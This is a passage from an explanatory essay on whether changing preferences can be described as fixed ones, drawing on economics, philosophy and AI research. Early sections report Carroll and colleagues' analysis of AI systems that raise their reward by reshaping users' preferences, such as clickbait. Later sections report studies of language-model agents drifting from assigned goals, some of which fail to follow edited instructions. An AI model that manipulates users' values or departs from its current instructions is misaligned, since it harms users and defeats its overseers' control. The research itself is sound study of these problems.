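No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
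| Real-time reward | the person at each step | changing people so that they are easier to please later |
| Final reward | the person at the end | any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | locking in early preferences, or making the later person miserable to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the AI | influence that those preferences favour, even if it leads away from them |
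| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | often nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the present person, for one step only | influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | influence that this state favours, even if it leads away from it |
| ParetoUD | every cognitive state the person could reach | only policies that none of them considers worse than inaction |

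We get real-time reward by including θ in the state and always using the person's current judgement. This has the same problem as c times x, because the AI can raise its score by choosing the values it will be judged by. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions, the AI will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward is higher after the change. Planning only one step ahead isn't a general solution, since clickbait gets an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later.

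Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't reliably protect those preferences either. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD avoids such outcomes by requiring every reachable version of the person to find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. If several policies pass, the AI must not choose one when another of them is better for some version and worse for none. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because natural Bob objects to any exposure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work but starts from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, which makes a general preference for inaction harder to defend.

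Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen a utility function over histories, including the history of the person's cognitive states, the problem always reduces to one with a single unchanging reward, as long as the state includes the whole past. So the redescription is always available, but the designer can't use it to decide which utility function to choose.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so no rule based only on the numbers can have the AI nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, as many people would want.

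## Can fixed tastes plus experience or information explain the change?

The all-or-nothing function fits any record of behaviour, but it doesn't explain why someone who ignored music at fifteen spends every evening on it at thirty. A better redescription would keep the person's tastes fixed, identify something else that changed, and show how that led to the new behaviour. Economists have mostly pointed to changes in skill and information.

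### Learning to enjoy music

The economist Alfred Marshall thought that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, disagreed. On their view, people use market goods, time and skill to produce what they actually want, such as music appreciation or social distinction. Practice makes a listener more skilled, so each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, and the listener produces more of it even though their tastes haven't changed.

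Suppose a listener has four free hours each evening. An hour of music yields 1 unit of appreciation at skill 1 and 3 units at skill 3. An hour of anything else yields 1 unit of other enjoyment. If M is the amount of appreciation and Z the amount of other enjoyment, the listener always maximises

U = √M + √Z.

| | Hours of music | Appreciation | Other enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
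| Skill 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The listener spends an extra hour on music because a unit of appreciation now takes 20 minutes instead of an hour.

Greater skill doesn't always lead to more listening. If the utility function were −1/M − 1/Z, the listener would cut listening from 2 hours to about 1.5 at skill 3 and still get more than twice as much appreciation. Listening time grows only if demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that people want much more of it when it takes less time to get.

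Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by reversing the argument. People want euphoria, and each dose makes later doses produce less of it. Suppose someone with the second utility function has 4 coins to divide between heroin and other things. When a coin's worth of heroin yields 1 unit of euphoria, they spend 2 coins on it and get 2 units. When it yields only a ninth of a unit, they spend 3 coins on it, so they use more heroin but get only a third of a unit.

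In these sums, each day's skill is given, but the people in Stigler and Becker's model look ahead. They count part of today's listening as an investment in future enjoyment, and some never try heroin because they foresee its effects.

### What the skill account predicts

"Their tastes changed" also fits the listener's extra hour, but it doesn't tell us whose tastes will change, or when. Stigler and Becker draw several predictions from their account:

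- Young people should get hooked on music more easily than old people, because they have more years in which to use the skill.
- Educated people should listen to more "good" music, if education makes it easier to acquire the skill.
- When a society changes permanently, the young should change their habits more than the old, who have already invested in skills that suit the old ways.
- A tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and of beneficially addictive ones a lot.

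The last prediction also depends on elasticity. Stigler and Becker think heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria was already insensitive to price, whereas people usually think addiction makes heroin users insensitive to price.

The evidence is mixed. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, describes a later model of addiction by Becker and Kevin Murphy. They pointed out that the share of Americans who smoked fell after the health risks became widely known, and took this as a sign that even addicts respond rationally to information. But smokers could respond that way even if smoking had changed their tastes. Studies also disagree about whether consumers foresee the effects of their own habits. One found that British consumers do, while another found that Americans are short-sighted.

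Critics also objected that addicts should be content if they were carrying out a plan that suited their fixed tastes, yet some check themselves into clinics. Becker replied that someone can take a reasonable gamble and regret losing it, since nobody knows in advance how addictive a drug will be for them. That could explain the regret, but it doesn't obviously explain why an addict would want a clinic to stop them from doing what they would otherwise choose.

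### Skill or taste?

A deeper problem is that we can't tell from how our listener spends the evening whether their skill or their taste for music has changed. At skill 3, t hours of music contribute √(3t) to utility, which is the same as 1.73 × √t. So a listener whose skill has tripled divides the evening exactly as an unskilled listener who had come to care 1.73 times as much about music.

The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in 1989. According to Jacobs, Cowen saw no radical difference between saying that listening makes music more relaxing and saying that it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel added that the modeller is free to choose the level of skill, how skill works and even what people ultimately want. Jacobs concludes that the theory is "practically irrefutable" in its pure form. This leaves Stigler and Becker open to their own complaint about changing tastes, which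 was that they allow "endless degrees of freedom".

An independent measure of skill would help us evaluate the skill account. We could test whether listeners can follow a theme through a symphony, for example, and see whether those who improve also listen more. If people's listening doubled while their scores stayed the same, that would count against the skill account, although its defenders could still say we had tested the wrong skill.

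Even the successful predictions may not depend on fixed tastes. Jacobs reports a proof by Frans Spinnewyn that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model of habit in which past consumption directly affects how much people enjoy things now, and people foresee this effect. The predictions seem to come from specifying how past consumption affects the present and assuming that people plan for it, and someone who believed that tastes change could make the same assumptions.

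The theory does better with fashion, because there we can observe what changes. Suppose the leading families in a town want to serve a different fruit from everyone else, and everyone else wants to serve the same fruit as the leaders. The leaders serve pears and the rest serve apples. The rest switch to pears, so the leaders switch to apples, and the rest soon follow. The fashion keeps changing while each family's preferences stay the same. According to Jacobs, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler also showed, in *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes* (1990), that fads can arise while people's preferences for distinction stay the same. We can test this explanation by checking whether families follow the fashion when they eat alone, since a family that cares only about distinction should have no reason to.

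### Belief or desire?

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "real or fancied". An advertisement may persuade people that jewellery will bring them more prestige, which they already wanted. This changes their beliefs about jewellery but not their basic desires, which are the desires that don't rest on any other desire. For example, a gatherer that wants pears because it thinks they will sell might have a basic desire for money. It will lose interest in pears if the buyer leaves town.

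Information can also change a basic desire without giving any reason to change it. Someone who reads that a friend has drowned may stop loving the sea, although they always knew that people drown. So a change set off by news may be more than a change in belief.

It can be hard to tell from choices whether beliefs or desires have changed, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. A probability of 0.5 with a utility of 4 contributes 2, and so does a probability of 0.25 with a utility of 8. Here are two accounts of an agent that will receive a pear tomorrow and may value it differently in wet and dry weather:

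| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of a pear if it rains | 4 | 8 |
| Utility of a pear if it stays dry | 3 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |

The second account halves the probability of rain and doubles the utility of a pear in the rain. It multiplies the probability of dry weather by 1.5 and the utility of a pear in dry weather by two thirds. If we rescale the utility of everything else the agent might receive in the same way, the two accounts agree about every choice it could make between options that don't affect the weather. So if the agent starts paying more for fruit that it will receive only if it rains, it may have come to think that rain is more likely, or to care more about what it eats on rainy days.

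The usual remedy is to assume that some prize, such as a coin, is worth the same to the agent whatever the weather. Then, if the agent will pay up to half a coin for a ticket that pays one coin if it rains, its probability of rain is 0.5. Leonard Savage's decision theory makes a similar assumption about all outcomes. The assumption is often reasonable, but the agent's choices about tickets can't confirm it, because an agent that thought rain half as likely could pay the same if it valued coins differently in wet and dry weather.

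### Paying to learn, paying not to change

We can learn more by asking what the agent would pay to bring about a change, or to avoid it. Suppose a gatherer will choose tomorrow between apples, which are worth 10 to it, and pears, which are worth 20 if they are sweet and 0 if they are sour. It thinks there is a 40% chance that they are sweet, so pears have an expected utility of 8 and it plans to gather apples. If it could taste a pear first, it would gather pears if they were sweet and apples if they were sour. Its expected utility would then be

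0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.

It would therefore give up as much as 4 units of utility for a taste.

This is an example of the value-of-information theorem. If an agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and keeps the same utility function, free information never lowers the expected utility of its best plan:

E[max over a of E(U(a) | information)] ≥ max over a of E(U(a)).

Here a is an option. The right side is what the agent expects if it chooses now, and the left side is what it expects if it chooses after learning. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and choose the same option.

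Now suppose that the gatherer faces a pill instead of a taste. The pill has a 40% chance of making it want pears however sour they are. By its present values, taking the pill is worth

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2,

compared with 10 if it gathers apples for certain. It would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid the pill. An observer who only watched the harvest would see a 40% chance of a switch to pears in both cases, but the gatherer would pay for the taste and pay to avoid the pill, much as the sophisticated agent B paid for a lock.

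Learning also can't produce a reversal that the agent fully expects. If the gatherer were certain that it would prefer pears whatever it learned from the taste, pears would already have the higher expected utility, and it would prefer them now. So a sophisticated agent B can't regard the switch it foresees as a discovery about which fruit is better.

An agent's willingness to pay shows only how the agent sees the change, and the agent may be wrong. A cult recruit, for example, may eagerly pay for what he believes is enlightenment. And some people avoid information because they would rather not hear bad news, not because they fear a change in their values.

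Sometimes the agent learns about itself. The economist Charles Plott suggested that people have stable preferences which they discover through practice and feedback, which resembles the view that a new want is really the discovery of an old one. Jacobs notes that no experiment could refute Plott's suggestion unless its supporters specified how much practice is enough. But someone who really sees a change as self-discovery should at least welcome a small trial, as the gatherer welcomed a taste of pear.

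### Changes in what matters

The philosopher Richard Bradley examines Becker's approach in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). In his first model, preferences change only because the agent receives new information. In the second, the agent's prior beliefs can also change, and in the third, its basic desires can too. For example, our gatherer might want pears because it has read that they are sweet, because it has become more optimistic about pears in general, or because it has started to like sour pears. Bradley warns that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

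Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give examples that are hard to explain by information alone, such as a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He already knew that he would die one day and that other people were poor. On their account, the crash changes which features of his options motivate him. Conversely, a poor person who grows rich may stop caring about poverty without forgetting anything about it.

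Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate this with four cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The agent has a fixed ranking of the combinations:

sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither

The agent's preferences depend only on the properties that currently motivate it. Suppose it is choosing between a healthy cake that isn't sweet and a sweet cake that isn't healthy. It prefers the healthy one when both health and sweetness motivate it, but the sweet one when only sweetness does. Its preference reverses even though the underlying ranking stays the same and it learns nothing new.

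Dietrich and List argue that we can't, in general, redescribe all such changes as learning with fixed preferences over more finely described outcomes. Learning rules possibilities out, so it can't easily explain someone whose preferences switch back and forth as the setting changes. It also can't explain a recovering alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he knows he would want to drink once inside. If he expected only to learn something in the bar, he would trust the choice he made there. We could keep adding facts for him to learn, but he would then need beliefs and preferences about all of them, which isn't psychologically plausible.

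They find another redescription more promising, in which the agent has a fixed preference between cakes as it perceives them and only its perception changes. They leave whether this account is better as a question for psychology. Even if the account is better, it doesn't give us one ordering of histories, because the agent still ranks the same two cakes differently at different times.

This model also can't explain a change in the fixed ranking itself, which must have happened if the agent preferred the sweet cake to the healthy one while both properties motivated it. But limits like this make a theory testable. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) adds the rule that people can change which attributes count only when they become aware of an attribute. For example, an employer who notices that race has influenced her hiring may decide to ignore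 it from then on. If the same attributes count in two periods, a person must make the same choices in both. Testing the model takes a lot of data, since the paper assumes that we observe choices from every possible menu in every period. Still, the model rules out some patterns of choice, so Stigler and Becker's complaint about endless freedom doesn't apply to every theory of changing preferences.

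### When learning and value change come together

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Our gatherer could work out how much tasting a pear was worth because it knew how much it would enjoy a sweet one. Paul argues that people who have never been parents can't know how much they would value being parents. Paul also argues that they can't rely on surveys of other parents, because averages don't show what the experience will be like for a particular person. If this is right, they can't work out how much they should give up to have the experience or to avoid it.

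Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson replied that not knowing what an experience will be like is a serious problem only for people who judge an outcome mostly by how it feels to live through. Someone who wants a child mainly to carry on the family farm can largely decide without knowing how parenthood feels. But that person may care much less about the farm once the child is born, and would still have to decide whether to follow their present values or their later ones.

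### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew faced this question while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers what he calls the "Unchanging Utility Solution", which denies that our utilities really change, and rejects it. He proposes that we should instead maximise the expected value of a weighted average:

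V(h) = w₁u₁(h) + w₂u₂(h) + …

Each u is one self's utility function, and each w is that self's weight. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies the same rule to an AI system, which would judge each action by both its present utility function and those it might have later.

Does this give an agent one fixed function after all? We can try it on agent B, which wants only apples on day 1 and only pears on day 2:

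| Day 1, then day 2 | Equal weights | 0.6 to the day 1 self | 0.6 to the day 2 self |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples, apples | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| apples, pears | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| pears, apples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| pears, pears | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If agent B uses the same column on both days, it has one fixed function and no conflict with itself. But if it gives the extra weight to whichever self is present, it uses the third column on day 1 and the fourth on day 2, and its ranking reverses as before.

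The weights also depend on a common scale. A utility function has no natural unit, so we could double all of the day 2 self's utilities without changing its preferences. With equal weights, this would turn a tie into a clear preference for two days of pears. Before agent B can average its selves' utilities, it has to decide how much an apple for one self is worth relative to a pear for the other, which neither self's preferences determine.

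A further difficulty is that our choices can determine which selves will exist. Suppose someone now rates parenthood 4 and a life without children 6, but would rate parenthood 9 after becoming a parent. If the present and future selves have equal weight, becoming a parent scores 6.5. Remaining childless scores 6, because the person's values then stay the same. Parenthood scores higher only because the average includes a self that wouldn't exist if the person remained childless. The average is still one fixed function if each history includes the values the person comes to have, but like the function c × x, it gives higher scores when people acquire values that are easy to satisfy.

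Even with fixed weights, Pettigrew's rule doesn't redescribe agent B's original preferences. If the day 1 self had a weight of 0.6 on both days, agent B would gather apples twice, and if the weights were equal, it would have no reason to prefer one harvest to another. No fixed pair of weights makes "apples, pears" better than all the alternatives, so adopting the rule would give agent B new preferences.

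## Can an observer tell which description is true of an agent?

Suppose an observer watches a gatherer that picks apples until a bell rings and pears after that. Its values may have changed at the bell, it may always have wanted apples before the bell and pears after it, or it may follow a rule without wanting anything. All three descriptions fit what the observer saw. One obvious way to choose among them is to prefer the shortest.

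### Counting bits

Suppose the gatherer acts 20 times and hears either a bell or silence between one action and the next. Its first action follows no observations, its second can follow either of two, its third can follow any of four sequences, and so on. A policy must therefore cover

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575

decision points. With two fruits to choose from, a policy with no pattern needs one bit for each point, or about 131 kilobytes. The all-or-nothing function, which rewards an agent only for following its policy, would have to contain the same list. "Apples until the bell, then pears" takes one line.

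Length is therefore a reason to doubt that a real agent follows a long, patternless policy. A commenter on Shah's post about coherence arguments wrote that the look-up table for an effectively random policy would be larger than the physical universe. Shah answered that the twitching robot is still possible. It ignores its observations, so 20 random twitches take only 20 bits to specify if there are two kinds of twitch.

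But length doesn't settle the gatherer's case. If the policy can be written in one line, so can the function that copies it. The descriptions in terms of values are also about equally long. "It wanted apples until the bell, then came to want pears" and "it has always wanted apples before the bell and pears after it" both mention the same two goals and the bell. We can turn either into the other by changing a few words, however complicated the goals are.

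### Wants and mistakes

The problem is worse if the agent might make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer can now also say that the gatherer has wanted apples all along and picks pears after the bell by mistake.

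Every reward function fits some planner, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce the observed policy. So even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function. We might hope to find the true pair by looking for the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. But these pairs all fit the gatherer, and all are very simple:

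| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| follows the rule whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the rule, 0 otherwise |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the rule, 0 otherwise |

No pair that fits the policy is much simpler than the pairs in the table. We can recover the policy from any pair that fits by applying its planner to its reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. We can build each pair in the table from the policy with a few short instructions, so none of them is much longer than that program.

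A realistic account of a person is probably longer. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from this bias has to include the size of the bias for each good. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments of this kind but present the claim as a conjecture. If it is right, looking for the shortest pair would lead us away from the truth.

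They also show that any sensible pair has an opposite of about the same length. For example, a gatherer that loves fruit and is good at finding it would behave in every situation exactly like one that hates fruit and is reliably terrible at avoiding it.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but think that any reasonable language would need only short programs for operations like picking the highest number. Another objection is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, since observation alone could not have produced this agreement.

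If the observer assumes that the gatherer rarely makes mistakes, they can reject the accounts on which it hates fruit or still wants apples after the bell. They still can't tell whether its values changed or it had a single time-indexed preference all along, because the gatherer makes no mistake on either account.

### Probable and predictive

Shah has suggested two tests for any definition of an AI system's "objective". The definition should be probable, meaning we can be confident that future systems will have objectives in this sense, and predictive, meaning that knowing a system's objective lets us predict how it will behave in situations unlike its training.

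Shah couldn't find a definition of "objective" that both helps predict new behaviour and can be expected to apply to deep learning systems. If an objective is any utility function that fits everything a system would do, then every system has one, but we can't work it out without already knowing how the system would behave. If the function must also be simple, it would help us predict new behaviour, but Shah sees no strong argument that deep learning produces systems with simple objectives. A function that fits only the behaviour seen in training is easy to find, but many other functions fit that behaviour equally well and give different predictions about what the system will do next.

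Shah would rather make predictions directly, by saying what a system has done in training, what we expect it to do in a new situation, and why. One commenter thought it would be absurd to stop talking about humans' goals, since talking about them helps us predict what people will do. Shah agreed that it helps with people, but pointed out that we have long experience of other people and can draw on our own minds, and that we have neither advantage with a new kind of AI.

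His advice makes predictions clearer but doesn't solve the observer's problem. For example, agent A would refuse a lock that forced it to gather apples on day 2, while a sophisticated agent B would pay for one. An observer who predicts a refusal has to give a reason, which will probably be a claim about what the agent wants.

### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in describing something as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system. A "device" turns inputs directly into outputs, whereas an "agent" has a goal and does what would achieve it. The calculation has three steps:

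1. Give "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each.
2. Work out how probable the observed actions are on each hypothesis, averaging over all the goals or all the devices under consideration.
3. Apply Bayes' rule: P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move using only its last move and whatever was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability of the path, so a lower score means a better fit:

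| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can switch |

On the last path, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before getting there. The hypothesis that the triangle is an agent with a fixed goal explains this path worse than the hypothesis that it is a device. If the agent's goal can switch with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the path is about 7 × 10²⁶ times as probable as it is with a fixed goal.

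This is weaker evidence for a change of goal than it looks, because the only fixed goals considered were the four balloons. We could add goals such as "magenta until step 20, then green". With 12 ordered pairs of balloons and, say, 60 possible switching times, there are 720 of these. If they are all equally likely beforehand, identifying the right one adds ln 720, or about 6.6, to the score. The switching agent's score of 30.3 already includes a similar penalty for its switch, so a fixed, time-indexed goal should fit about as well.

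Repeating the run would give us more evidence. If the triangle turned at step 20 every time, the description with a time-indexed goal would have to include the time of the turn only once, while the description with a switching agent would have to include it again for each run. But this would show only that the switch is regular. Agent B's values also change at a regular time, overnight, and we would still have to offer something like the lock to distinguish it from agent A.

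### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Later work replaced this choice between two hypotheses with a scale. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) first choose the things the agent might care about and a utility function over them. For each level of success an agent could reach, they find the most random behaviour that reaches it, to assume as little as possible about how the agent works. They then take the one that best predicts what the agent does and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses.

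For example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to its actual move is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

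If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score that any function of the chosen things achieves. But if those things include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's points make any policy optimal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the actions out, and warn that the result depends heavily on what we include. We can see this by scoring a gatherer that picks apples on day 1 and pears on day 2:

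| What the gatherer might care about | Highest score |
|---|---|
| having as many apples as possible after both days | 0 |
| what is in the basket at the end | 0.69 |
| which fruit goes into the basket on each day | 1.39 |

A wish for a mixed basket predicts one day of each fruit but not the order, so it gives the actual history a probability of one half. Random guessing gives it a quarter, and the score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 0.69. Agent A's utility function includes the dates, so it predicts the history perfectly and scores 1.39. We can score agent B's days separately. A wish for apples explains day 1 and a wish for pears explains day 2, each scoring 0.69, for a total of 1.39 again. The measure gives no reason to prefer either description.

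It also shares a limitation with Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. A policy that minimizes some utility function scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give minimizing policies a negative score instead, which amounts to assuming that agents are trying to succeed.

One of their experiments shows that the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the goal that produced it. They computed the best way for an agent to reach a goal region on a windy grid with a cliff, then enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the true reward function fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when they searched for the most predictive reward function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if it wanted only those.

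### How many goals would lead to this policy?

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, measure a policy's coherence without choosing a particular goal. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence is the probability of getting it by the second method divided by the probability of getting it by the first.

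Suppose we pick a random reward for each fruit on each date in the two-day gatherer example. "Apples, pears" is then the best plan a quarter of the time. Choosing at random among the four plans also gives it a quarter of the time, so its coherence is 1. If the rewards can't depend on the date, the best plan is always two days of the same fruit, so "apples, pears" has a coherence of 0 and "apples, apples" has a coherence of 2. The answer again depends on whether we allow the agent to care about dates.

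Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. They computed optimal policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without access to the rewards. The most useful clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state forever less often. Optimal policies also tended to visit states with more ways out.

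The classifiers could detect that a policy was pursuing some reward, but they revealed little about which one, since they couldn't distinguish optimal policies for reward functions with many rewards from those for functions with few. A follow-up, *Measuring coherence and goal-directedness in RL policies*, applied the method to standard reinforcement learning environments. Its classifications of new policies matched the researchers' intuitions about which were coherent, but the researchers had no other standard for checking the classifications.

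### Failing to foresee one's own choices

Some agents seem to lack a stable goal because they predict their own later actions badly. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study models that choose one step at a time, based on how likely each action would be if they were going to succeed. In their example, a racer chooses between a ridge and a forest. The forest path gives a 3/4 chance of success whatever the racer does later. The ridge leads to certain success if the racer turns the right way at a fork, and to a chasm otherwise.

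Suppose the model treats its later choices as random. It gives the ridge a 1/2 chance of success, so it takes the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. But at the fork it would always choose the correct path, because the other path never leads to success. If it accounted for this, it would take the ridge with probability 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.57.

The model resembles a naive agent, since it wrongly predicts its own later behaviour, but its goal never changes. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces this incoherence. So a model that becomes more consistent with further training may have become better at predicting itself rather than acquired a more stable goal.

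### Do language models' goals drift?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for patterns in the preferences that language models state across many scenarios. It found that the preferences of more capable models fit a consistent utility function better, and concluded that value systems emerge in these models. But a function that fits a model's answers at one time may not fit them after a long task. A model's actions may also differ from its stated preferences.

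Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how models behave over time by putting four of them in charge of a simulated investment fund and telling them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but never a direct order to change. The drift score measured how much less of the budget a model invested in line with its goal than in a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

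When the goal was simply stated, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them to pursue only their assigned goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits first, as a means to cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps.

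The models' statements followed the same pattern. Arike and colleagues asked them at the end of the hardest test what goal they were pursuing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named it in most runs.

The model may have changed its investments because its values changed, or because it was responding to new information. The emails worked best when they suggested that changing course would be helpful, for instance to pension funds. A model with a lasting preference for being helpful might change its investments because it had learned what people wanted.

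Some evidence suggests a simpler cause: models copy earlier text in the conversation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message repeating one token, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They consider this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies nonsense also can't buy stocks, which is scored as drift even though the model hasn't acquired a new goal.

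*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

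In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers edited its original instructions to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. So "drift" in these studies means departing from the current instructions, and a model can drift by continuing to pursue its old goal.

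Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test only 10 times per model. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much better once they told it explicitly to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Taking over from another model had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, so we can't assume that a model that drifts in one task will drift in others.

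### Where does the agent end?

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same while people use the model. At each step, the model uses these weights to turn the conversation so far into probabilities for what comes next. So it follows one fixed rule from history to action, although the rule may involve chance. Drift within a conversation fits this rule because it is a case of history-dependence, like the eater wanting an orange after a week of apples.

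In the takeover test, Qwen3-235B stuck to its goal when it had produced the earlier steps itself and drifted when GPT-4o mini had produced them, though its weights were the same in both cases. Retraining, by contrast, changes the weights, so the same conversation can then lead to a different action.

But a fixed rule is not the same as fixed values, since agent B follows one policy while its values change. Whether a model's values have changed depends on what we count as the agent:

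| What counts as the agent | Drift in a conversation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| the weights | same rule, different input | different rule |
| the weights and the conversation so far | possible change of values | possible change of values |
| the weights and the process that trains them | same rule, different input | possibly the same rule, different input |

Suppose a model prefers profits at step 1 of a conversation and lower emissions at step 30. If the agent is the weights, its values haven't changed, because a new conversation started at either step would show the same preference for profits. If the agent includes the conversation, its ranking has reversed, and its values have changed unless something it learned explains the reversal. If the agent includes the training process, even retraining may be just another input to a larger rule, such as "learn from this data, then act".

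No experiment on the model can show which boundary of the agent is correct, but different boundaries suit different purposes. Someone halfway through a task with an AI agent is dealing with the weights and the conversation together, and may have to start again if the agent's aims have shifted. A company deciding whether to use the model for another task cares more about the weights.

### Looking inside

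If we could see how a system chooses, we might not have to infer its goals from its behaviour alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network could reveal its goals in a way that holds up in new situations. They also plan to apply their measure to a network's internal states, though they note that research on how networks work internally is at an early stage.

Suppose we opened up the gatherer and found that one part scores possible plans and another carries out the highest-scoring one. If something rewrote the scoring part overnight, that would suggest a change in values. But finding the same scoring part on both days would not prove the values were fixed. The part might take the date as an input and count only apples on day 1 and only pears on day 2, in which case the gatherer would be agent B.

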